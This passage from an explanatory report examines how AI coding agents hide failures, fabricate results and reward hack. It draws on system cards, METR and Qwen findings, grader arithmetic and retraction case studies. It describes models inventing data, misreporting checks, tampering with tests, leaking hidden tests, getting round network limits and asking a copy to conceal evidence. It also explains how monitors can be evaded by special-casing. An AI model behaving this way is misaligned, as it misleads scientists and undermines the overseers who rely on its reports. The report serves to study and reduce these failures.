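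The last example points to a weakness in the 81%. An agent's result files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the researchers slightly changed reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry somewhere. Most fabricated numbers could therefore have been counted in the "different experiment" row. Numbers invented from nothing might match less often, since the changed numbers were close to real results. Even so, the 81% alone can't establish that misattribution is more common than fabrication.

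The individual examples are better evidence. When a paper reports exactly the baseline's score for the new method, a mix-up is much more likely than a coincidence. A missing number doesn't prove fabrication, because the agent may have calculated it without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. But when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "different experiment". All the papers come from one benchmark, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

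Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the usual problem is poor record-keeping, and that much of it would disappear if agents inserted numbers from their result files automatically instead of retyping them. This is good advice for copying errors, but some of the misattributed numbers may be adjustments. An agent that reports the baseline's 0.9992 as its own method's score might have read the wrong line, or it might have picked the number that made the method look better. Careless errors should make the new method look worse about as often as better, whereas adjustments would mostly favour it. The study's four labels don't record whether an error favoured the new method, so the study can't separate the two.

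Both 0.097 and 0.23 are wrong as the mean trend, so the difference matters less to someone who reads only the paper than to someone who checks its numbers. A search for 0.23 in the climate scientist's results file would find nothing, but a search for 0.097 would find a match, which might make the number seem confirmed. In the labelled samples, a check that only searched for a number's value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

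### Honesty tests on Claude Opus 5

Some developers test for related behaviour before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes a test that closely resembles the ten-station case. Under the heading "Uncritically reporting flawed results", Claude receives a dataset and a little existing code for analysing it. Either the data have a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandles them, for example by setting broken measurements to 0. The test measures whether Claude points out the problem. Opus 5 did so in every case, as did the earlier Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

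This is encouraging for a scientist who gives Claude an old script that fills in zeros. But the flaws were obvious, and other people had supposedly introduced them. An agent whose own step fails has to report a flaw it created, often after hours of work and with a finished result at stake. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, and the judge found false claims of completed work in 11 of them. The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at finding errors in a short script and still misreport a long project of its own.

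A second test, "Lazy investigation", is less relevant to research. Claude has to find out why a job on a computer cluster is failing and take the right action. The evidence is confusing, and a careless investigator would take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the correct conclusion on every problem, but the correct response was always to take no action, so a model that never acted would also avoid the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the older Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

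Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, reports that it was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But the card also gives five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of a human researcher, two of which Anthropic labels "Fabrication" and two "Cheap verification skipped".

Anthropic also looked for false reports outside these tests by using other Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes of Opus 5. It found cases where the model claimed reasoning or validation steps that did not appear in its private reasoning. Most involved mathematics. In one, the model had to choose the correct folded version of a cube. In its private reasoning, it only guessed that B was the usual answer to this kind of puzzle, but it told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges.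 The review also found some episodes in which the model invented program output for work it had not done.

During internal use, fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses misled the user about the computation behind an answer. That figure includes only cases at least as severe as an example Anthropic describes, and automated monitoring presumably misses some. The figure also covers all kinds of requests, many of which give a model no reason to adjust a number, so the rate for research code could be much higher.

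Anthropic gives an example that is a small version of the 1.3 correction. A multiple-choice question asked for a company's working capital (current assets minus current liabilities). Claude calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, but this was not among the options. It guessed that the intended answer was 3,600 and presented that as the result of the subtraction. In its private reasoning, it noted that showing the 2,400 would reveal the inconsistency, and it left that figure out of the answer.

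## Why coding models learn to do this

An automatic grader that checks only the chosen letter would have given Claude no marks for saying that the working-capital question had no correct option, but a guess could have earned full marks. Much of the training of coding models relies on similar graders, which use unit tests instead of an answer key.

### How a test score can reward a hack

A coding model first learns to predict text, including large amounts of public code. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model tries tasks and training software adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. The Qwen Team builds its coding tasks from real repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It puts a project back into its state before the repair and uses the tests that came with the repair as the grader. In simplified form, one round of training has four steps:

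1. The model makes many separate attempts at the task, each with its own commands, edits and test runs.
2. The grader runs the tests on the final code of each attempt and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
4. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts.

The grader checks the final code but not how the agent arrived at it. If an agent tries to fix the code, fails, and then hard-codes the expected output, step 3 makes hard-coding more likely. The agent's message to the user doesn't affect the score either, so a misleading report isn't penalized.

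Let p be the probability that an honest solution passes, and q the probability that a hack passes without a penalty. If the score only counts passes, an honest attempt earns p on average and a hack earns q. Training therefore favours the hack whenever

q > p.

Suppose that p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, and that 10 of the first 100 attempts are hacks. Of the 90 honest attempts, 27 pass, and of the 10 hacks, 6 pass. Hacks were 10% of the attempts but are 6 / 33 = 18% of the passes. If the next round's attempts have the same mix as this round's passes, the odds of a hack double each time, because q / p = 2:

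| Round | Attempts that are hacks | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 33% | 27% |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | 53% | 7% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress. Real training makes smaller adjustments than this, and it can improve the model's honest work, which raises p. But as long as q stays above p, training pushes the model in the same direction.

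A model has to try the hack at least once before training can reward it. More capable models find more ways to cheat, which may be one reason they sometimes cheat more. The task also matters. On a routine repair with p = 0.9, the same hack has a lower expected reward than honest work.

### When a penalty reverses the choice

Now suppose that a monitor catches the hacks that make up the other 40%, and that each one costs the agent c points. A hack then earns

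q − (1 − q)c = 0.6 − 0.4c

on average, and the honest attempt still earns 0.3. The honest attempt does better once c exceeds (q − p) / (1 − q) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

| Penalty | Task | Honest attempt | Hack | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.60 | Hack |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.40 | Hack |
| 0.75 | Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.20 | Honest attempt |
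| 1 | Impossible | 0 | 0.20 | Hack |

The last row is a problem for research. A penalty of 1 is enough on ordinary tasks, but if the data file is empty, no honest solution can pass, and the hack again scores higher. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 to prevent this. Alternatively, the grader could keep the penalty at 1 and give more than 0.20 credit for an accurate report that the task is impossible.

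A very large penalty can discourage honest attempts, because monitors make mistakes. If the penalty is 20 and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.11 on average, so the agent would do better to submit nothing.

A penalty also applies only to the hacks that the monitor detects. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of edits to the tests but only 20% of special cases in the code, and that every hack it misses passes the tests and earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 1, editing a test earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while special-casing earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, twice the 0.3 that honest work earns. Training would then replace test edits with special cases, and the monitor would flag less cheating.

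### Evidence from training runs

The Qwen Team reviewed the attempts of one of its models on training tasks and compared how often attempts with each kind of suspicious behaviour passed:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
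| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the testing software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the first two behaviours passed more often than average, but these averages don't show whether tampering with tests improves an agent's chance of passing, because they don't compare p and q on the same task. An agent may tamper mainly when its honest attempts are failing. If honest work would have passed only 20% of the time on those tasks, a 47.3% pass rate is a strong incentive to tamper. The team had also removed later changes from the project histories and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it, so some hacks were already harder in the training set-up the table describes.

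Some training tests are wrong. The Qwen Team found tests that required a spelling mistake in the output, and tasks that referred to private chat messages the agent couldn't read. On such a task, code fitted to the test scores 1 while a correct solution scores 0. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those that one Qwen model never solved than among those it usually solved. Training sets evidently contain by accident the kind of contradictory tests that ImpossibleBench includes on purpose.

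Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports hacks during training. An automated review of several hundred thousand training episodes found that the model sometimes deleted failing tests, invented missing input data or put placeholder data into what looked like working systems. In about 0.01% of episodes, it got around a network restriction and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. In the simplified model above, a hack that starts at 0.01% of attempts and doubles its odds each round makes up more than half of attempts after 14 rounds. Whether a real hack spreads depends on whether the episodes that contain it score well, so developers have a reason to look for hacks while they are still uncommon.

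These findings show that hacks occur in training and that tests can reward them. The best evidence that the reward matters is that passes obtained by hacking almost disappeared when the Qwen Team improved its grading (the figures are under the remedies below).

### Explanations that do not need a test

Training on graded tests explains special-casing well, because a special case is only useful for passing a test. It explains less well why a model would make a failing analysis script appear to succeed when the script has no tests, and people have proposed several other causes.

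Jamie Twiss suggested in IEEE Spectrum that assistants learn this behavior from their users. Developers can treat a user's acceptance of code as a sign that the code is good, and users tend to accept code that runs. The formula above then applies, with the user's approval in place of a test. The climate scientist is more likely to be pleased with a clean 0.20 than with a message that three files did not load, unless she notices the missing stations.

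Twiss's hypothesis is untested. Its premise is realistic, since the Qwen Team does train on user feedback and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. The team considers this signal relatively robust, reasoning that users judge code by whether it is useful to them. This is reasonable for a website, where a user can see that a button does nothing. But a mean of seven stations looks the same as a mean of ten, so a user's approval doesn't show which one the code computed. An experiment could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model, one on users' immediate reactions and the other on their reactions after they have checked the result.

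Models may also be imitating human programmers. Much production code catches errors so that a service keeps running, and a model that learns to predict such code will learn to write it. This could explain the most common case, a `try` block that skips unreadable files in the first draft, before any test has failed. Parris's scanner also found hidden failures in human-written files, but fewer than in files attributed to AI tools, so imitation may not explain the whole rate. Imitation is also a poor explanation for a Celsius converter with a special case at exactly 100 °C. Counting swallowed exceptions in the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

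A model could also learn this habit from code written by earlier models. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training data for Claude Opus 5. If such data includes code that hides errors, and the developer's filters miss it, a model could learn to write similar code without being rewarded for it.

Pressure in the prompt is easier to study because researchers can change the prompt and run the agent again. In SciIntegrity-Bench, removing the pressure to finish mainly made agents more open about the data they invented. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, believes that cheating rates also depend on the surrounding software's prompts and the exact wording of the task. Any measured rate therefore partly reflects the instructions, but different models given the same instructions cheat at very different rates, which suggests that training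 also matters.

The last possible explanation is that models aren't trained to give up on tasks they can't solve. If every training task is supposed to have a solution and an agent that gives up scores 0, the model is never rewarded for saying that a task is impossible. On ImpossibleBench, permission to give up reduced cheating far more for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.1, so models seem to differ in how readily they give up when allowed to. No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical models trained with and without credit for giving up, so this explanation rests mostly on reasoning about how training tasks are scored.

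These causes can act together, and which one matters most probably varies by case. An agent might write a `try` block out of imitation and then keep it because the tests passed. It might omit the skipped files from its report because no grader read the reports.

### Whether "cheating" implies intent

Reinforcement learning can produce a hack without the model intending one. In the example above, the scores alone raised the share of hacks from 10% to 78%. The model did not need to represent the hack as a hack or have any view about the user. METR's definition of cheating does not depend on motive either. It covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids.

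Some models appear to recognize that they are breaking a rule. Anthropic studied the internal activity of Mythos 5 during reckless or destructive actions, and the model's system card concludes that it was aware the actions were transgressive. Anthropic did a similar analysis after a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 opened a website by a method its instructions ruled out. In its private reasoning, the model argued that the rule didn't apply. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced terms such as "deceptive" and "dishonest", along with speculation about how a grader would view the action. There was no grader, since this was not a training episode. The speculation is consistent with a habit learned in training and carried into ordinary use, although the tool's translations are only suggestive.

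A model can knowingly break a rule without intending to mislead anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness, combined with an assumption that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Such an agent might skip a file to get the job done, even though it knows the scientist wouldn't like it. Other incidents are harder to explain this way. METR mentions a case, reported to it by OpenAI, in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

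If an agent has misread an ambiguous instruction, a clearer instruction should fix the problem, as it did in Ozer and Nti's small tasks. If the agent has learned to pass checks by any means that works, a clearer instruction may only change how it passes them, and the scientist needs a check that the agent can't influence.

### Reward-hacking rates in developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their newer models do better. Each company tested its own models, and the tests change from one model to the next, so the results don't form a single trend.

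Anthropic introduced a test with impossible coding tasks in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and repeated it for Mythos Preview. It ran the test once with no extra instructions and once with a prompt that discouraged hacking. A second test uses impossible tasks on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an e-mail that doesn't exist. The hack there is to write the e-mail first and then forward it, which is much like inventing the mountain data. Anthropic presents the results in charts, and two pages of third-party notes on the card, *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, give the values:

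| Test | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding | No extra instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding | Discourages hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible desktop tasks | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible desktop tasks | Discourages hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview had the lower rate in every row, and the discouraging prompt worked better on it. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the desktop tasks when given the same kind of prompt, though this may be chance. The improvement on coding without such a prompt is modest, and Anthropic describes the coding rates as "slightly lower". All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with as few as 40 runs. In a test of that size, the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% would be three runs.

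The series then stops. No impossible-coding test appears in the contents lists of the cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026). For Opus 5, Anthropic instead reports a substantial improvement in how often the model discloses its own bad or lazy behaviour. But people inside and outside the company who tried the model before its release complained that it made overconfident claims and made up data. The model could disclose more on one test and still fabricate data in ordinary use, and neither finding shows what Opus 5 would have scored on the impossible-coding test.

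OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming checks it had not done. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. Both ratios are for the longest reasoning setting, and OpenAI left out the standard instructions that discourage such deception.

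OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Milder flags, which include those for overstated confidence and overstated claims of success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. Serious flags, for actions a user would strongly object to, fell from 73 to 34. Reward hacking and deception were among the categories that declined.

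The monitor based its flags on the model's private reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the decline could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. Astra also showed signs of recognising a test more often, in 9.6% of these tasks against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check does not account for incriminating information that Astra may have left out of its reasoning.

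One outside test in the card is closer to research. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave the models a simulated study in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to conclude much from the difference. The testing lasted three days, and in the longest-reasoning setting Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples.

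### How the scoring of cheating changes measured ability

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

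When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
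|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and attempts, because the readings treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 3 / 10 = 30% if cheating counts as failure, 7 / 10 = 70% if it counts as success, and 3 / 6 = 50% if the tester discards the four tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the choice of rule can change it a lot, especially when there are few long tasks.

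METR could not accurately measure an agent's ability with any of these scoring rules. An agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success mixes programming skill with skill at finding loopholes. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

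METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In its card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

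A scientist who compares assistants by their benchmark scores faces the same uncertainty, and she usually doesn't know how the benchmark treated cheating. If two models both score 70% but one cheated on 40% of the tasks, they will perform very differently on her data.

### Training remedies and their results

Removing reward hacking should lead to better research code, and it may also prevent other misbehavior. Anthropic's research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model that learns to reward hack in training can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations.

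The most direct remedy is to make hacks harder. The Qwen Team, for example, removed later changes from project histories because those changes often contain the solution. The team found such measures insufficient because a stronger model discovers shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Mythos Preview's downloads also suggest this, since the model occasionally got past the network restrictions in its training environment.

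A second remedy is to remove bad tasks. The Qwen Team built an agent that judges whether each training task's instructions are clear and whether its tests match them. The second judgment is harder because it requires working out what the tests check. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same. In terms of the formula, the filter removes tasks where p is close to zero for reasons other than difficulty.

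The team then combined this filter with a monitor that reads the whole record of each attempt, including the commands and edits, and not just the final code. It reports these results on three versions of the SWE-bench repair tasks:

| | Without filter and monitor | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by hacking | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without hacking | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Sum of the two | 68.79% | 61.09% |

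The total pass rate fell by almost eight points while the share of clean solutions rose by twenty, so the better model looks worse if judged by passes alone. The result also suggests that hacking in training does harm beyond the bad solutions themselves, since a model rewarded for shortcuts gets less practice at real repairs. However, "clean" means only that the reviewers found no hack, so any hack they missed was counted as clean.

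OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, then tests whether the lesson carries over to unfamiliar situations. In one test, agents had to solve extremely hard computer-security problems, and OpenAI had planted a second copy of the answer on a system outside the task. One agent, Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Another, Astra, never did. It solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs and finished nearly all the others without a solution, which is what a scientist should want from an agent that can't solve a problem. OpenAI had not trained on planted answers of this kind, but it had changed many other parts of the training, so the result can't be credited to the penalty alone. OpenAI also warns that the absence of such attacks in this test doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere.

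Penalties based on a monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor, as in the special-casing example above, which is why METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's private reasoning. If a model lost points for writing "I will hard-code this" in its reasoning, it might stop writing the sentence and still hard-code the answer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could detect it, but added that a later model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying if it had merely learned to evade detection. Astra's card, published about two months later, reports fewer problems and less revealing reasoning. The less revealing reasoning makes the lower rates harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove METR's worry right.

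Some hacking can be prevented without retraining. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, worked with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on ImpossibleBench puzzles. They recorded the model's internal activity as it reasoned and compared passages where it moved towards a hack with passages where it declined one. The difference gives a "hacking direction", and at each step they could measure how far the activity pointed that way. If the value exceeded a threshold τ, they reduced it to τ:

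new value = min(old value, τ).

For example, with τ = 2, a value of 5 becomes 2 and a value of 1 stays the same. Ordinary reasoning is therefore mostly unaffected. Meek and colleagues report a significant reduction in hacking with little loss of the model's abilities. They also found that the directions identified in coding tasks reduced hacking in tasks without code.

Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt also worked well, although the researchers expect it to weaken in long runs, where the agent's software has to shorten earlier text to make room. Changing the internal activity requires access to the model itself, so a scientist using a commercial assistant can only try the written principles.

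## How a hidden failure becomes a false scientific result

Better training has made models hide failures less often, but they still do it sometimes. Some wrong numbers will therefore reach a scientist who has to decide whether to believe them. Some of those she believes will then reach the reviewers and readers of her paper.

### Why research code gets little checking from use

If a shop's website charges the wrong price, customers complain within hours. The climate scientist is the only user of her program, and she may run it only once, to produce one figure. Most researchers also have no known answer, like her 0.26, to check their results against.

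In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that software and science differ most in how much running the code can verify. An agent that writes a program to a specification can run it against tests, and each failed test rules out a wrong version. When an agent analyses data, a successful run shows only that the code runs. Whether vitamin D affects depression, for example, is a question about people, and answering it takes experiments that the agent can't perform.

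To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. For every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the score on a depression questionnaire changed as follows:

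| Instruction | Change in score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The −0.045 lies inside the wider interval, so the agent that found no link may have used an analysis too imprecise to detect one. But either result could have been the main finding of a respectable-looking paper, and neither agent had to hide a failure to produce it. If one agent had silently dropped some participants, a reader probably couldn't have told from the number.

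Peer reviewers may not notice a hidden failure either. Fa and Culjak describe review of such studies as a plausibility filter, in which reviewers judge whether the account is coherent, the methods are acceptable and the finding is new. They can do this without opening the code, which often cannot be run anyway. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in R, a statistics language. In a clean environment, 74% failed on the first run, and 56% still failed after an automated clean-up. A script that suppresses its exceptions would do better on this test than one that stops when a file is missing.

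After publication, other scientists use the number without seeing the program that produced it. Someone who models mountain snow might copy the 0.20 from the abstract and would have no reason to ask how many stations it covers.

### Surprising results get more checking

Any climate scientist who got 1.34 °C per decade, the result of deleting the decimal commas, would recheck her code. She probably wouldn't recheck it if she got 0.20 and didn't have the spreadsheet. Checking surprising results more carefully is a reasonable way to spend limited time, but it makes researchers more likely to miss errors that produce normal-looking results.

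An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10 of 100 analyses contain a hidden failure. Researchers catch 80% of the wrong results that surprise them and 10% of those that match their expectations. The number that survives depends on how many of the ten look as expected:

| | 7 of 10 look as expected | 3 of 10 look as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and missed | 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
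| Surprising and missed | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| False results that survive | 6.9 | 4.1 |

If e is the share that looks as expected, then

10 × (0.9e + 0.2(1 − e)) = 2 + 7e

false results survive. The code fails equally often in both columns, and the researchers are equally careful.

A random error, such as a misplaced decimal point, can put a result almost anywhere, so the result often surprises the scientist. The failures that agents hide are less random. An agent that invents a mountain trend picks a believable one, and an agent that adjusts a factor aims for the number the scientist wants. Both practices raise e. Hiding a failure behind a plausible value therefore does more harm than a random error, even if it happens no more often.

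Selective checking also changes which published results deserve trust. Suppose that 54 of the 90 sound analyses match expectations and 36 don't, and that researchers discard the errors they catch. With e = 0.7, the literature then contains 60.3 expected results, of which 6.3 (10%) are wrong, and 36.6 surprising ones, of which 0.6 (under 2%) are wrong. This calculation leaves out flukes, which are probably more common among surprising results. Still, researchers may never have checked a result that nobody doubted. If they caught 80% of the errors in both groups, only 2 errors would remain, whatever the value of e.

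### What a wrong number does

The harm depends on what the failure changes. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study led from University College London, reports real examples of several kinds of failure. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease and had it redo a published analysis from either a general aim or a detailed plan. Seventeen of the 18 runs given only the general aim finished. Most of the errors were ordinary bugs rather than substitutions, but they also produced no error message.

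**Bias** means a result is systematically too high or too low, like the 0.20. In the published eye study, every five extra letters a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. The detailed plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of this calculation, along with the reason. The agent repeatedly included it anyway, and in four of the eight completed runs with that plan, the increase was only 22% to 26%.

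False precision is harder to notice because the estimate itself may be right. The agent treated every eye as independent, although a patient's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes. The data therefore contain less information than the same number of independent eyes would, so the reported uncertainty is usually too small. The published study's code also treated eyes as independent, so comparing the two sets of results would not have revealed the problem.

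One run produced a false positive. The agent reported that one of two drugs was significantly better at helping patients reach good vision, and it drew a clinical conclusion from that result. The published analysis had found no such difference.

A false replication appears to confirm a result but shares its fault. In two of the three versions of Claude tested, all six independent runs from the general aim left out the same 184 eyes, giving 5,794 instead of 5,978, because the agent had written a strict inequality (such as < instead of ≤) in the rule for including them. Repeating an analysis with the same model exposes only errors that vary from run to run, so a researcher who gets the same count three times will feel reassured by a number that may still be wrong.

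False results waste the time of people who follow them up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) observes that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow, partly because cells need time to grow. The company builds such agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem. An agent can produce a false drug effect in an afternoon, and a laboratory might then spend a year trying to reproduce it.

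A single failure can have several of these effects at once. One run in the eye study divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. This raised the model's score for ranking patients from 0.749 to 0.867, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same run reversed another finding, and the agent wrote that patients with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. A clinician would probably have looked for the mistake, but the agent explained the surprising result without checking it.

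The study covers one dataset and one model, so it can't show how common each kind of damage is. The researchers also had a published answer to compare with, which a scientist doing new work would not have.

### A sign error in five papers

Hidden software errors affected published research long before AI assistants existed. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. Because of such an error, the group retracted three papers in December 2006 and the other two soon afterwards.

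To find a protein's structure, crystallographers shine X-rays at a crystal of it and measure the pattern of spots that results. The spots come in pairs, and a small difference in strength within each pair helps to locate the atoms. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, writes this difference as

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

where h, k and l identify a spot and |F| is its amplitude. The group converted its measurements with a program whose source code was unavailable, and that program swapped the two terms. If the true amplitudes were 105 and 100, for example, the program gave −5 instead of +5. The calculated map of the protein then came out as its mirror image.

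Jeffrey repeated the mistake on purpose with good data from two other proteins. The usual measures of quality hardly changed, because the mistake reversed the sign of the differences but not their size. A crystallographer with sharp data would notice that the protein's spirals twist the wrong way, but the direction is very hard to see at the resolution of the first MsbA study.

The one warning was that the group's models fitted the measurements badly according to the free R factor, which compares a model with measurements kept out of the fitting, much like a held-out test. The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points. Jeffrey thinks the group put getting this figure into the "publishable range" ahead of carefully comparing the model with the map. An agent that keeps changing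 its code until a test passes can make the same mistake.

Some specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, is quoted in Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* as saying that his group knew the structure was wrong "but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when Dawson and Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein. By the time the five papers were retracted, other papers had cited them 729 times. Chang told Gawrylewski that he had not questioned the software at the time.

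The error also harmed scientists outside his laboratory. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biologist Gregory Petsko, who knew of scientists who couldn't publish results that contradicted the structures, and of at least one who lost a grant for the same reason. People had come to expect the wrong structure, so correct measurements looked surprising and were checked more strictly. Jeffrey adds that the group's earlier structures influenced how it read its later maps. This is partly why the five papers agreed, so they only appeared to replicate one another.

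Other errors are easier to find. According to The Scientist's *PLoS journal retracts phylogenetics paper*, Barry Hall retracted a paper on evolutionary trees after a colleague noticed a discrepancy. Because of a software bug, the paper had reported no correlation between confidence in a tree's branches and the tree's accuracy, when there is one. Hall wrote to a mailing list in his field so that nobody would build on the mistake.

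### What retractions can reveal about AI-written code

People wrote the code in both of those cases and in the other examples that Li and colleagues cite, which come from papers published from 2019 to 2023. Those examples include a fault in scripts that chemists used to interpret measurements of molecules, an error in a NASA climate model of Mars, and analysis errors that invalidated findings about microbes in cancer.

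None of these is a confirmed case in which AI-written code hid a failure and a journal later retracted the paper. In the closest documented examples, Schwartz caught Claude's adjusted plot before he published, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* wrote their papers for a benchmark rather than a journal.

Few or even no such retractions would be weak evidence that the problem is rare, partly because errors can take years to find. Five years passed between Chang's first paper and the structure that disproved it. At that pace, an error in a paper from January 2026 would be found in January 2031.

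It is also hard to establish who wrote the faulty line. A `continue` statement that skips three stations looks the same whether a student or an agent typed it. Researchers may no longer have the execution log, and a retraction notice can list the cause only as "a coding error". Small biases may never lead to a retraction, and people are least likely to investigate failures whose results match their expectations.

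These losses multiply. Suppose that 1,000 papers contain a failure hidden by AI-written code, that someone finds 5% of them within two years, that half of those lead to a retraction, and that one notice in ten mentions AI. The expected number of visible cases is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5.

All these figures are invented, and the argument can't show that the 1,000 papers exist. Auditing a random sample of recent papers, with their code and logs, would be far more informative than counting retractions.

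### The case that agents improve research software

Agents can also make scientific results more reliable by repairing the software that produces them. In a July 2026 field report, Li and colleagues describe eight projects, mostly in biology, in which people used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite research programs.

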